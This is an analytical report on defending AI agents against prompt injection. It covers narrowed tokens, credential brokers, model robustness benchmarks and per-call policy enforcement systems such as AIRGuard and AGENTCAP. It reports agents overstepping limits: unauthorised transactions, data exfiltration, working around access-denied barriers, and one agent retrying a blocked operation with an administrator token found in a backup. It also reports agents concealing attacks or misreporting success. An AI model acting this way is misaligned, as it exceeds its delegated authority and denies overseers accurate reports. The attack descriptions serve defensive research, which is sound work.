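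RFC 8693 addresses the delegation chain, in which the main agent passes the employee's token unchanged to a sub-agent. With token exchange, the main agent trades that token for a narrower one. *Agent Identity Security*, an explainer from the authorisation company Permit.io, describes a new token that permits reading one folder for one task. The token also has a field that records the user and each agent in the chain, so the service receiving the request can identify all of them. The issuer's policy determines how narrow the new token is, and if the issuer returns an equally broad one, the exchange records the delegation but doesn't limit it.

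A bearer token's main weakness is that anyone who copies it can use it. RFC 9449, known as DPoP, fixes this by having the issuer tie the token to the holder's public key. With every request, the holder signs a short proof with the matching private key, and the service checks the proof against the token. Someone who has copied only the token cannot produce the proof.

The private key therefore has to be harder to steal than the token. In the Drift case, DPoP would have helped only if the intruder could not also take or use the keys from the systems they had entered. DPoP also doesn't stop an agent from making the wrong request itself. Surapani and colleagues note that proof of possession does not establish that a model chose a tool for an authorised purpose. If text in an invoice leads the accounts assistant to request a change to a supplier's bank details, the assistant's software will sign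 that request like any other.

A credential broker combines several of these measures. In Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, the example is an agent that monitors a company's cloud systems:

1. The agent proves its identity to the broker and states what it needs, such as read access to performance data.
2. One part of the broker checks the request against policy and the agent's usual behaviour. This part has no access to credentials.
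3. If it approves, it signs the decision. A second part, which cannot make policy decisions, then issues a token for that operation. The token lasts 60 seconds and is tied to the agent's key.
4. The agent uses the token and has to ask again before it can query a database or send a message.

Riskier requests need a person's approval. The broker also plants fake credentials among the real ones. An attempt to use a fake is a strong sign that something has gone wrong, so the broker then revokes everything the agent holds.

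Hartman's agent still handles a short-lived token. The proxy in Anthropic's hosted agent service protects more completely against disclosure because the model has no token to reveal.

However, the broker becomes an attractive target. Hartman cites LiteLLM, a gateway program that stores companies' keys for dozens of AI services. Attackers compromised it in March 2026, in a campaign that affected an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. Hartman blames the concentration of long-lived credentials in one place, but a broker may concentrate them too. Hartman proposes separating policy from storage, so that someone who breaks into the policy part finds no credentials. This helps, but an intruder who can read the stored keys directly can use them without the broker's approval.

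A broker also protects only the secrets that people put in it. The coding assistant in Udinmwen's report found passwords in environment variables. A broker would have prevented that exposure only if the developers had removed the passwords from the machine.

### Official work and adoption

NIST began its work on agent identity by consulting industry. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a draft concept paper in which Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked about least privilege. The paper sets no requirements. According to Hartman, the standards under consideration are OAuth 2.0, zero-trust architecture (which checks every request instead of trusting whatever is inside a network), SPIFFE and SPIRE. SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity, and SPIRE is software that issues and manages those identities.

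Hartman counts more than 20 individual submissions at the IETF on agent identity and authorisation, and three formal working groups there that deal with parts of the problem. The broker is one of these submissions, and Hartman describes it as an early-stage draft. Another, AIMS, covers how agents prove who they are. Surapani and colleagues explain that AIMS treats an agent as a program with delegated authority and keeps a record of the user the agent is acting for.

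The three RFCs are finished standards for general use, so firms do not have to wait for these projects. However, there is no common way to describe what a person has approved. Surapani and colleagues find no widely adopted vocabulary that services could enforce for a task's purpose, the agent's role or the chain of delegation. The problem is worse when a request goes from one company to another, because the receiving service may trust the agent's platform without knowing which person the agent is serving.

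There is little documented adoption of credentials that carry less authority, and some of it followed incidents. After the Drift thefts, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its third-party connections every week. Salesloft shortened sessions on its internal systems and stopped using personal access tokens to reach its GitHub code. TurboGeek reports that GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol on GitHub. Such counts of failures do not measure what share of agents use brokers or holder-bound tokens. The protocol uses OAuth for authorisation, but Hartman notes that the protocol does not cover how programs should store those credentials or decide when to issue them. Surapani and colleagues conclude that few documented deployments can reliably trace an agent's actions to a person, keep them within what that person delegated and let the person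 contest them afterwards.

### Misuse within a narrow scope

A narrow token can still do harm within its scope, since a token for drafting payment lists also permits a draft against a fake invoice. Ordinary OAuth scopes make this worse because they are coarse. For example, Surapani and colleagues note that a scope for sending e-mail does not specify the recipient, the content or the task. In the Drift thefts, the intruder also seems to have stayed within the tokens' scopes. Google found no flaw in the core Salesforce platform, which accepted the intruder's requests because the tokens permitted them.

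Proving the agent's identity does not solve this either, so *Agent Identity Security* proposes a signed record much like the authorization envelope. Services would compare every request with this record. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can already carry details of a particular transaction, so a token could permit a payment of a stated amount to a stated account. Some designs issue a capability token for a single action.

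Someone still has to fill in those details. If the model takes the account number from a supplier's invoice, the supplier has in effect written part of the permission, and a correctly signed token will authorize a payment to the wrong account.

The objection is correct, but it is a reason to add further checks, not to keep broad tokens. The e-mail tokens in the Drift case opened only the connected mailboxes. With a token for the whole company's mail, the intruder could have read far more without any extra effort.

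The more practical worry is that narrow tokens mean more requests, some of which need a person's approval. Claude Code's option not to ask again spares users repeated questions, but it also led to working passwords ending up on GitHub. If a broker interrupts people too often, they will want the same kind of shortcut.

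## How far a model's own judgement protects it

A firm could accept fewer approvals and broader tokens if the model reliably ignored instructions from people without authority. The best commercial models now do so most of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with up to 15.

Both figures come from a benchmark of indirect prompt injection that the security firm Gray Swan built with Anthropic, other developers and the UK and US government bodies that test AI models. Participants in a competition attacked leading models in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. They tried to make agents do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. After removing duplicates, Anthropic and its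 partners kept 1,130 attacks that transferred well between models. Anthropic tested its own models without their additional safeguards, so its scores measure only the models' own resistance to the attacks.

| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
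| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The gap between companies is large, but the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic reached its competitors' models through their public services, which may add safeguards of their own. Anthropic also warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the other models, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was a target in the competition that supplied the attacks. Opus 5 came out later, so none of the attacks had been tuned to it.

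### What training achieves

Developers build resistance to prompt injection through adversarial training, in which they attack a model during training and reward it for staying on task. OpenAI automates the attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find successful injections. The model under attack must also keep completing legitimate tasks.

GPT-Red, an automated attacker, finds weaknesses that people miss. OpenAI had it attack GPT-5.1 in a private copy of an earlier Gray Swan competition. It found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, while human red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) found one in 13%. GPT-5.1 is an old model by now, but Gray Swan collected its attacks from competition participants, and an automated attacker might have done better against the models in the table.

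OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's own attacker, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, with safeguards enabled, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. The failure rate fell about eighteenfold against GPT-Red and about threefold against Gray Swan's attacks. The two measures differ, which may explain part of the gap, but a model probably also scores better against the kind of attacker used to train it.

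Astra's 8.5% doesn't belong in the table beside Opus 5's 2.0% because the two scores come from different sets of attacks. OpenAI's set is larger, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model with a published score on both, did worse on OpenAI's.

Even the ranking of models can depend on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's in-house results for indirect attacks, which succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The order is reversed on the Gray Swan benchmark, where attacks succeeded more than twice as often against Luna as against Sol.

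### Filters on what the model reads and does

Anthropic puts two filters around the model in some of its products. One, which Anthropic calls a prompt injection probe, inspects each tool result before the model acts on it and flags text that looks like an injected instruction. It serves a different purpose from a role probe. The other is a classifier that checks the model's proposed tool calls and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic calls the combination auto mode. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a related feature, Auto-review, in which a second model reviews certain commands and blocks any it classifies as unsafe.

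Anthropic tested auto mode on browser agents in 129 environments it had kept out of training. Professional red-teamers supplied the attacks, and Anthropic chose environments in which the agent was certain to see them. Each attacker had ten attempts per scenario. The table gives results with extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason at length before it acts.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
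|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |

The filters account for much of the zero success rate against Opus 5, on which The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its title. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in almost a third of attempts without the filters and in one of 1,290 with them. With auto mode on, Opus 4.8 did nearly as well as Opus 5, which attackers could seldom fool even without the filters.

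In the unaided scores, resistance also carries over poorly from one setting to another. Mythos 5 came second on the Gray Swan benchmark but failed in almost 30% of browser attempts. Sonnet 5 was the weakest Claude model on Gray Swan's attacks and the strongest in the browser.

A score of zero also has a margin of error. A system that attackers could break in 2.3% of all scenarios would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through 129 randomly chosen ones unbroken. The browser results also measure only the benefit of the filters, because Anthropic does not report here how many legitimate actions auto mode blocked.

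Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both filters, because one works on incoming text and the other on outgoing actions. That's a sound design, but some attacks could get past both because neither the text nor the action looks suspicious or dangerous. Suppose an invoice lists a new bank account and contains no instructions. The first filter has nothing to flag, because the text looks like any other invoice. If the accounts assistant then drafts a payment to that account, the second filter has nothing to flag either, because the payment looks routine. The firm changes a supplier's account only after a phone call, but neither filter has that information.

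### Attackers who adapt

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attackers who adapt to a defence can often get past it, even if it had looked strong on fixed tests. Anthropic cites that work as a reason not to rely on static benchmarks. The Gray Swan set is a static benchmark of 1,130 attacks, so Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves by trial and error.

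In coding, Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With extended thinking and no safeguards, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5, compared with 7.03% against Opus 4.8. It still succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The filter on tool results reduced these figures to 0.18% of attempts and 4 scenarios. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded in 0.54% of attempts against Opus 5 without safeguards, and in only one of 14 scenarios.

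In February, VentureBeat reported that a single prompt injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts.

These tests are in some ways harsher than real attacks. Shade practised on the same scenarios in which Anthropic then scored it, and few real attackers get 200 attempts at a system they know that well. Anthropic makes the same point and adds that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. The coding test was easier on Opus 5 in one respect, because it reused attacks that Shade had learned on earlier models. When Opus 5 came out, Anthropic was still setting up the bounty programme that pays people to attack the new model directly.

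### Repeated attempts

The Gray Swan results make it possible to test the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For Opus 5, *p* is 0.2% and *n* is 15:

1 − 0.998¹⁵ ≈ 3.0%

Anthropic reports 2.0%. Rounding doesn't fully explain the gap, because even a *p* of 0.15%, the lowest value that rounds to 0.2%, gives 2.2%. The same gap appears for other models, and it widens with more attempts. The Opus 4.5 figures come from an earlier Gray Swan test, which The Decoder reported in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

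| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula gives too high a figure because it assumes that every scenario is equally weak. If a model resisted every attack in 27 of the 28 scenarios and failed 5.6% of the time in the last one, its average failure rate would be 0.2%. After 15 attempts, an attacker would have a 58% chance of success in the weak scenario and none in the others, for an average of 2.1%. That is close to the reported figure, although the true pattern is surely less extreme.

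Anthropic's computer-use test produced almost exactly this pattern. Shade succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times, and every success came in the same scenario. With 200 attempts per scenario, that is a success rate of about 7.5% there. If the weakness had been spread evenly across all 14 scenarios, Shade would have had at least one success in about nine of them.

Most deployments have robust workflows, and an attacker who keeps failing against one will probably go on failing, but a few have weak workflows that an attacker who finds them will get into quickly. A firm can't tell from the average attack success rate which kind it has.

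Even a low success rate can produce many successful attacks when many agents are exposed. The expected number of successes is the number of attacks times the average success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. If a million agents each met one attack as good as those in the benchmark, a rate of 0.2% would mean about 2,000 successes. This is not a forecast, because most planted injections are much cruder. But Anthropic points out that one piece of text on a public page can reach every agent that reads it, without the attacker having to choose a target. A success rate that one firm could reasonably accept may therefore still make such an attack worthwhile for the attacker.

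### Opus 5.5 and pasted text

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and describes it in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), it ties with Claude Fable 5.1 for the lowest attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark. The model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

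However, Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own messages. Anthropic classes this as a regression from Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Digital Matters could find no figure for the size of the regression.

The weakness makes sense given how models tell sources apart. If the accounts assistant fetches a supplier's e-mail with a tool, the harness labels the e-mail as a tool result. If an employee instead pastes the e-mail into the chat and asks for a summary, the harness correctly labels the whole message as the user's, because the employee sent it. The model then has to work out from the words alone where the request ends and the supplier's text begins. A filter that inspects only tool results will also miss the pasted e-mail. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* advises developers to mark pasted text, which helps the model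 tell it apart from the request.

Cheaper models matter too, because companies use them for large volumes of repetitive work. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, improved markedly. Anthropic's current flagship is newer still, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra. The detailed figures for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra therefore describe models slightly behind the best now on sale.

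### Agents that hide what happened

A success rate measures how often an agent carried out the attacker's instruction, but not whether the user could have noticed. In the public competition that Gray Swan's benchmark builds on, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) scored both whether the agent was hijacked and whether it concealed the attack. Their co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK and US testing bodies, so the main developers evidently consider concealment worth measuring.

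If the accounts assistant changes a supplier's bank details and delivers a normal-looking payment list without mentioning the change, the manager has no chance to step in. Mentioning it in the summary would give the firm a few hours to phone the supplier. The attacker may not need to ask the agent to keep quiet about the change. A model that has taken the change for part of its job has no particular reason to flag it, and in the tests by Lia and Dipta, agents often made an unauthorised change and then reported success.

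Concealment also weakens the common safeguard of having a person review the agent's final answer. The reviewer needs a record of the agent's actions produced by the software that carried them out.

### The case for limits outside the model

The argument for putting limits outside the model rests on four premises:

1. A model complies with its instructions only with some probability.
2. Attackers can try again.
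3. A deceived model cannot vouch for its own decision.
4. A rule in a prompt produces no decision that other software can enforce.

People who would rather rely on the model can reply that its resistance, though imperfect, is now high enough for many uses, and that outside checks block legitimate work and irritate users. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" and was more excited by this than by any of the model's capability scores. The reply is stronger than it would have been a year ago, but it answers some of the four premises better than others.

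This argument is strongest against the point about probability. Firms don't demand certainty from their staff, and fraudsters fool clerks too. Firms should judge a model by how often it fails multiplied by how much harm each failure does. If an assistant only drafts summaries, a 0.2% failure rate under serious attack is probably fine. But a firm needs the rate for its own workflow, and Shade's results show that the rate in one scenario can be many times the average. A firm can commission its own tests, but it would have to repeat them whenever it changed the model, the tools or the instructions.

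Retrying is less of a threat than the simple formula implies, and failed attempts can expose an attacker. Anthropic also observes that attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking. This is true of an assistant that one firm built for itself, but less true of a coding agent or browser extension that anyone can install. An attacker can buy the same product and practise in private until an attack works, so the victim's logs record only the successful attempt. The person who planted text in a copied GitHub project seems to have practised in roughly this way.

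The premise about vouching is right about the agent itself, because asking the accounts assistant whether a change is legitimate means asking a model that has just read the attacker's text. A second model can still help, and the browser results are the best evidence for that. But those results give little support for relying on the agent's own judgement, since the improvement came from separate filters that could stop the agent whatever it had decided. The auto-mode classifier is already a kind of limit outside the agent's model, but it is a weak one because it was trained to recognise dangerous actions and has no information about what this employee authorised.

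OpenAI has directly measured how much written rules in a prompt affect agents' behaviour. It gave agents workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, each of which could be completed safely. It ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions telling the model when to stop and get the user's approval. The tests did not involve prompt injection.

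| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy helped the weaker model a great deal. It helped Astra much less, and it did not reduce Astra's rate of data exfiltration. Astra still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of cases, even though it had been given the rule and no attacker was involved. Software that refused any transaction without a recorded approval would have stopped these, provided that every transaction had to pass through it.

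That condition matters because models look for other routes when one is blocked. In a separate test, OpenAI examined how agents respond to barriers such as access-denied errors. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around them in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and the agents were trying to finish their assigned task. But if a limit covers one tool and leaves another way to get the same result, it will sometimes fail even without an attack. This is why Saltzer and Schroeder wanted every access checked.

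### What a check has to be worth

The objection about cost is harder to dismiss, and the answer depends on the agent. Suppose *a* serious attacks reach it each year, each succeeds with probability *p*, and a success costs *L*. Suppose too that the agent does *N* legitimate tasks, that an outside check wrongly blocks a share *b* of them, and that each one costs *c* to put right. If the check stops every attack, it pays for itself when:

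*a* × *p* × *L* > *N* × *b* × *c*

Suppose the accounts assistant faces twenty attacks a year, 0.2% of them succeed, and each successful attack loses the firm $100,000. The expected loss is $4,000 a year. If the check wrongly blocks 2% of the year's 5,000 tasks, and each blocked task takes $15 of a clerk's time to finish, the check costs $1,500 a year, so the firm should install it. If an assistant's worst mistake is a misleading summary that costs $100, the same attack and success rates give an expected loss of $4 a year, and the check would cost more than it saves.

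Expected loss is a poor guide when a single failure could ruin the firm, and *a* is very hard to estimate. Still, the inequality explains why people disagree even when they have read the same robustness figures. Reducing *p* to a tenth also reduces the left-hand side to a tenth, so some checks that were worth having with last year's models no longer are.

Other limits have almost no downside, so the model's resistance barely affects whether to impose them. The accounts assistant never needs to release a payment, so taking that permission away blocks none of its legitimate work. This makes *b* zero, and the limit is worthwhile however good the model becomes. The dispute is mainly about general-purpose agents, whose needs are so hard to predict that a strict check will often be wrong.

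### What OpenAI and Anthropic conclude

OpenAI stated in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reported the statement along with doubts about whether agents can ever operate safely across the open web. Anthropic's browser test seven months later recorded no successful attacks. This is compatible with OpenAI's statement, because the test covered only one set of attacks against one set of defences, while OpenAI was addressing whether anyone can eliminate the problem. GPT-6 Astra's results also show that a company can hold OpenAI's view and still cut its failure rate sharply.

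Anthropic calls preventing prompt injection one of its highest priorities and has published some of the best scores of any developer, but it doesn't rely on the model alone. It says Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, always runs with the filter on tool results, even for users who leave auto mode off. Whenever Astra uses tools in its work for customers, OpenAI monitors it for signs of misaligned behaviour.

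The regression in Opus 5.5 gives firms a practical reason to follow their example. Upgrading from Opus 5 would have left the permissions on a firm's accounts system unchanged, but it would have made the firm slightly safer against attacks in text its agent fetches and less safe against attacks in text its employees paste, possibly without anyone there noticing.

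## Checking each action before it runs

A check between the model and its tools works the same way whichever model a firm uses. In the accounts assistant, the harness already receives every tool call the model proposes, so it could reject a call before attaching the credential. Security engineers call the point where such a check happens a policy enforcement point.

Surapani and colleagues argue that software should decide on each call before it runs, instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start. The check receives the proposed operation, its target and its arguments, along with a record of who delegated the task, the limits on that delegation and the content the agent has read. It compares the proposal with those limits and allows or refuses the call. Some systems can also run the call in isolation or ask a person to decide. After a refusal, the model usually receives an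 error message and can try something else.

Every call has to pass through the check, because the model can try something else after a refusal. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, some of them behind a gate that refused destructive requests. One agent, running a DeepSeek model, attempted the same operation seven times with several credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The gate refused every attempt. A service that checked only the credential would presumably have accepted the administrator's token. The gate refused requests in only 5 of 90 steps.

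The firm also has to prevent the assistant from bypassing the check. If the assistant can run its own code and read a long-lived credential, it can call the accounts system without going through the harness.

### How AIRGuard decides

AIRGuard, the system that Qin and colleagues built to prevent authority confusion, first rewrites each tool call in a standard form, because different agent frameworks have different names for the same operation. The normalised action has four parts:

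ā = (κ, *y*, *e*, *s*)

Here κ is the capability, such as reading or sending, *y* is the target, *e* is the expected effect, and *s* is the influencing resource, the content that most influenced the call. AIRGuard determines the expected effect from the call itself, not from the agent's explanation of it.

It then compares the action with an authority record. For the accounts assistant's weekly task, the record might look like this.

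| Field | Meaning | In the accounts example |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Who granted the authority | The employee, within the firm's policy |
| Subject | Who may use it | The assistant, in this session only |
| Scope | Which targets it covers | This week's invoices, their purchase orders and one draft list |
| Lifetime | When it ends | When the assistant delivers the list |
| Allowed capabilities | What the subject may do to those targets | Read, match and draft |
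| Default | What happens to anything else | Block |

The issuer must be a trusted source. AIRGuard treats a record as invalid if its issuer is a web page or a tool's output, so an invoice cannot grant permission even if it looks official.

Each step of a task can have its own record, which may narrow the task's authority but never expand it. For example, while the assistant opens an invoice, it could be limited to reading that invoice. If a later step needs more authority than the task allows, a trusted issuer has to grant it.

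Suppose the assistant reads an invoice that matches its purchase order but also contains a request to change the bank details, and the model proposes two calls.

| | Draft the payment | Change the bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Draft | Edit a payee |
| Target | This week's list | The supplier's record |
| Expected effect | The manager sees a new line to approve | Future payments go to another account |
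| Influencing resource | The invoice | The invoice |
| Within the authority record? | Yes | No, on both capability and target |
| Decision | Allow | Block |

The same invoice prompted both calls, but the employee's task covers only the first.

For sensitive calls, AIRGuard also estimates whether the risk is low, ambiguous or high. It then chooses one of seven decisions: allow, audit, ask, inspect, sandbox, quarantine or block. A high estimate can make the decision stricter, but a low one cannot make an unauthorised call allowed.

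Finally, AIRGuard logs the action, the authority behind it, the decision and the outcome. It uses this log to evaluate later calls. For example, sending a message may be fine on its own, but AIRGuard treats it more strictly if the agent has just read a secret.

### The same policy as a prompt and as a check

Qin and colleagues tested whether a model would follow AIRGuard's policy if they simply put it in the prompt. They ran GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, a set of 50 legitimate tasks and 100 attacks in areas such as finance, law and software. Another team built the platform behind DTAP-150.

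| Setting | Attack success rate | Benign task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22% | 86% |
| Policy in the prompt | 17% | 86% |
| Policy enforced by AIRGuard | 4% | 75% |

With 100 attacks, the drop from 22% to 17% is only five attacks, which could easily be chance. The drop to 4% is too large to be easily explained by chance. Enforcement also reduced completion of legitimate tasks, though with only 50 of these tasks, the size of the reduction is uncertain. The reduction is probably real, because it occurred with every model tested on DTAP-150.

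The second test, AgentTrap, covers malicious agent skills and helper files, and has 91 attacks and 50 legitimate tasks. Four of AIRGuard's five authors also helped build AgentTrap. Each cell below shows the result without a defence, then with AIRGuard.

| Model | Attack success, DTAP-150 | Benign completion, DTAP-150 | Attack success, AgentTrap | Benign completion, AgentTrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
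| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% → 6% | 94% → 76% | 20.9% → 3.3% | 88% → 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% → 1% | 90% → 72% | 36.3% → 5.5% | 88% → 84% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22% → 4% | 86% → 75% | 13.2% → 8.8% | 94% → 90% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 27% → 3% | 90% → 78% | 63.7% → 9.9% | 94% → 94% |

AIRGuard reduced attacks in all eight comparisons. The loss of legitimate work was small on AgentTrap but large on DTAP-150, at 11 to 18 percentage points. A firm whose agent does the kind of work in DTAP-150 would probably find that loss hard to accept.

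AIRGuard's lead over rival defences is less certain than its lead over no defence. On AgentTrap with GPT-5.4-mini, attacks succeeded 22.0% of the time against ARGUS and 18.7% against MELON, compared with 13.2% with no defence. Either those defences helped the attacker or the results vary a good deal from run to run. In one AgentTrap case, an attack against ARGUS was scored as successful even though the agent had refused and made no tool calls. On DTAP-150, ARGUS stopped about as many attacks as AIRGuard, but the agent completed only 52% to 60% of legitimate tasks.

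### Where the policy comes from

A check can only be as good as the policy it enforces. Three other systems from 2026 differ in how they get their policies and how much they use language models.

In AGENTCAP, developers write the policy and no language model takes part in the decision. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe how it works:

1. The agent proposes a call and declares its purpose, choosing from a list that the policy permits.
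2. A policy engine checks the purpose, the source of sensitive arguments, the agent's recent record, any steps that must come first, and any forbidden combination of permissions.
3. If everything passes, the engine signs a capability token for that action, resource, agent and session.
4. A separate gateway verifies the token and forwards the call.

In the banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The agent must already hold a valid token for checking the balance. The engine also rejects a payment if the recipient's account appears only in untrusted content. An agent loses its permission to write after its second forbidden request and all its permissions after its third.

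*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each request. The model receives the user's request and a reviewed list of tools, but no outside content. The policy specifies which tools the task needs, how often the agent may use them and where each sensitive argument must come from. Ordinary software then checks every call against the policy. If the policy omits a legitimate step, a second, isolated model can approve an addition.

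*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. A model drafts general rules from tool specifications, legitimate tasks and past attacks. A solver searches the rules for contradictions and security gaps, and administrators review them before deployment. While the agent runs, a model extracts some of the facts about each call, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, and fixed rules determine whether the call is allowed.

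| System | Who writes the policy | A language model's part in the runtime decision |
|---|---|---|
| AIRGuard | The user's task and the firm's policy supply the authority | It may help estimate risk, but cannot grant authority |
| AGENTCAP | Developers, before deployment | None |
| ToolFence | A model, for each request | It reviews permissions missing from the policy |
| ActGov | A model, with a solver and administrators checking its work | It extracts facts, and fixed rules decide |

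Other teams built all the benchmarks in the next table. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, ASB adds poisoned memory, and MCPTox uses poisoned tool descriptions. AgentLAB spreads its attacks over many steps, and AgentDyn has open-ended tasks that change as the agent works.

| System and model | Benchmark | Attacked cases | Attack success | Change in benign completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
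| AGENTCAP, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 949 | 45.6% → 5.1% | −3.1 points |
| AGENTCAP, GPT-5.4 | AgentDojo | 949 | 33.2% → 0% | −7.2 |
| AGENTCAP, GPT-4o | InjecAgent | 1,054 | 23.2% → 8.6% | −3.9 |
| AGENTCAP, GPT-5.4 | InjecAgent | 1,054 | 12.0% → 0% | −2.0 |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | AgentDojo | 609 task–attack pairs | 21.2% → 0% | −2.0 |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | ASB | Part of the benchmark | 40.2% → 4.2% | −4.3 |
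| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | MCPTox | 150 | 38.1% → 6.1% | −1.8 |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | AgentLAB | Part of the benchmark | 76.3% → 29.4% | −1.3 |
| ActGov, DeepSeek-v4-pro | AgentDojo | Test half | 6.1% → 0% | −12.3 |
| ActGov, DeepSeek-v4-pro | AgentDyn | Test half | 8.6% → 0.7% | −16.7 |

The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because the models and attacks differ. Even on AgentDojo, the attack success rate without a defence ranges from 6% to 46%. ActGov's benefit looks small relative to its drawbacks here partly because its DeepSeek agent resisted most attacks without a defence, which left few for ActGov to prevent.

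Advance knowledge of the tasks also helped two of the systems. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AGENTCAP's policies from the benchmark's tools and user tasks, then froze them before running attacks. Zhang and colleagues developed ActGov's rules on one half of each benchmark and tested them on the other. When they applied rules from AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of legitimate tasks, versus 60% with rules developed on AgentDyn. A policy written in advance may therefore suit the accounts assistant better than it suits a general-purpose agent.

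When a model writes a policy for each request, the policy should adapt better, but it can leave out something the task needs. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AGENTCAP with Progent, an earlier system in which a model generates a policy for each task. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the two had about the same attack success rate, but AGENTCAP completed 78% of clean tasks and Progent 68%. Progent often blocked legitimate calls whose arguments its policy didn't cover.

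ToolFence's second model is meant to correct such omissions. In a test on ASB with Llama 3.3-70B, removing that model cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, while attack success hardly changed. Using a model to judge every call instead was slightly less secure and took 3.6 times as long as running with no defence, compared with 1.8 times for the full system. AGENTCAP makes its decisions without a model, and one advantage is speed. Each of its checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

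### Where checks fail

Qin and colleagues examined the attacks that got past AIRGuard on AgentTrap with the two GPT models, 8 with one and 9 with the other. In 5 of the 8 and 6 of the 9, AIRGuard let the decisive action through because it did not detect that the action made the attack possible.

In the accounts example, the hardest call to recognise as harmful is a draft payment to the new account on the invoice. The capability and the target are both within the assistant's authority, and only the account number is wrong. AGENTCAP and ToolFence can avoid relying on a judgement of risk by requiring the account number to come from a trusted source, such as the firm's own supplier records. When Li, Cao and Xiao removed ToolFence's argument checks in the Llama test, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%.

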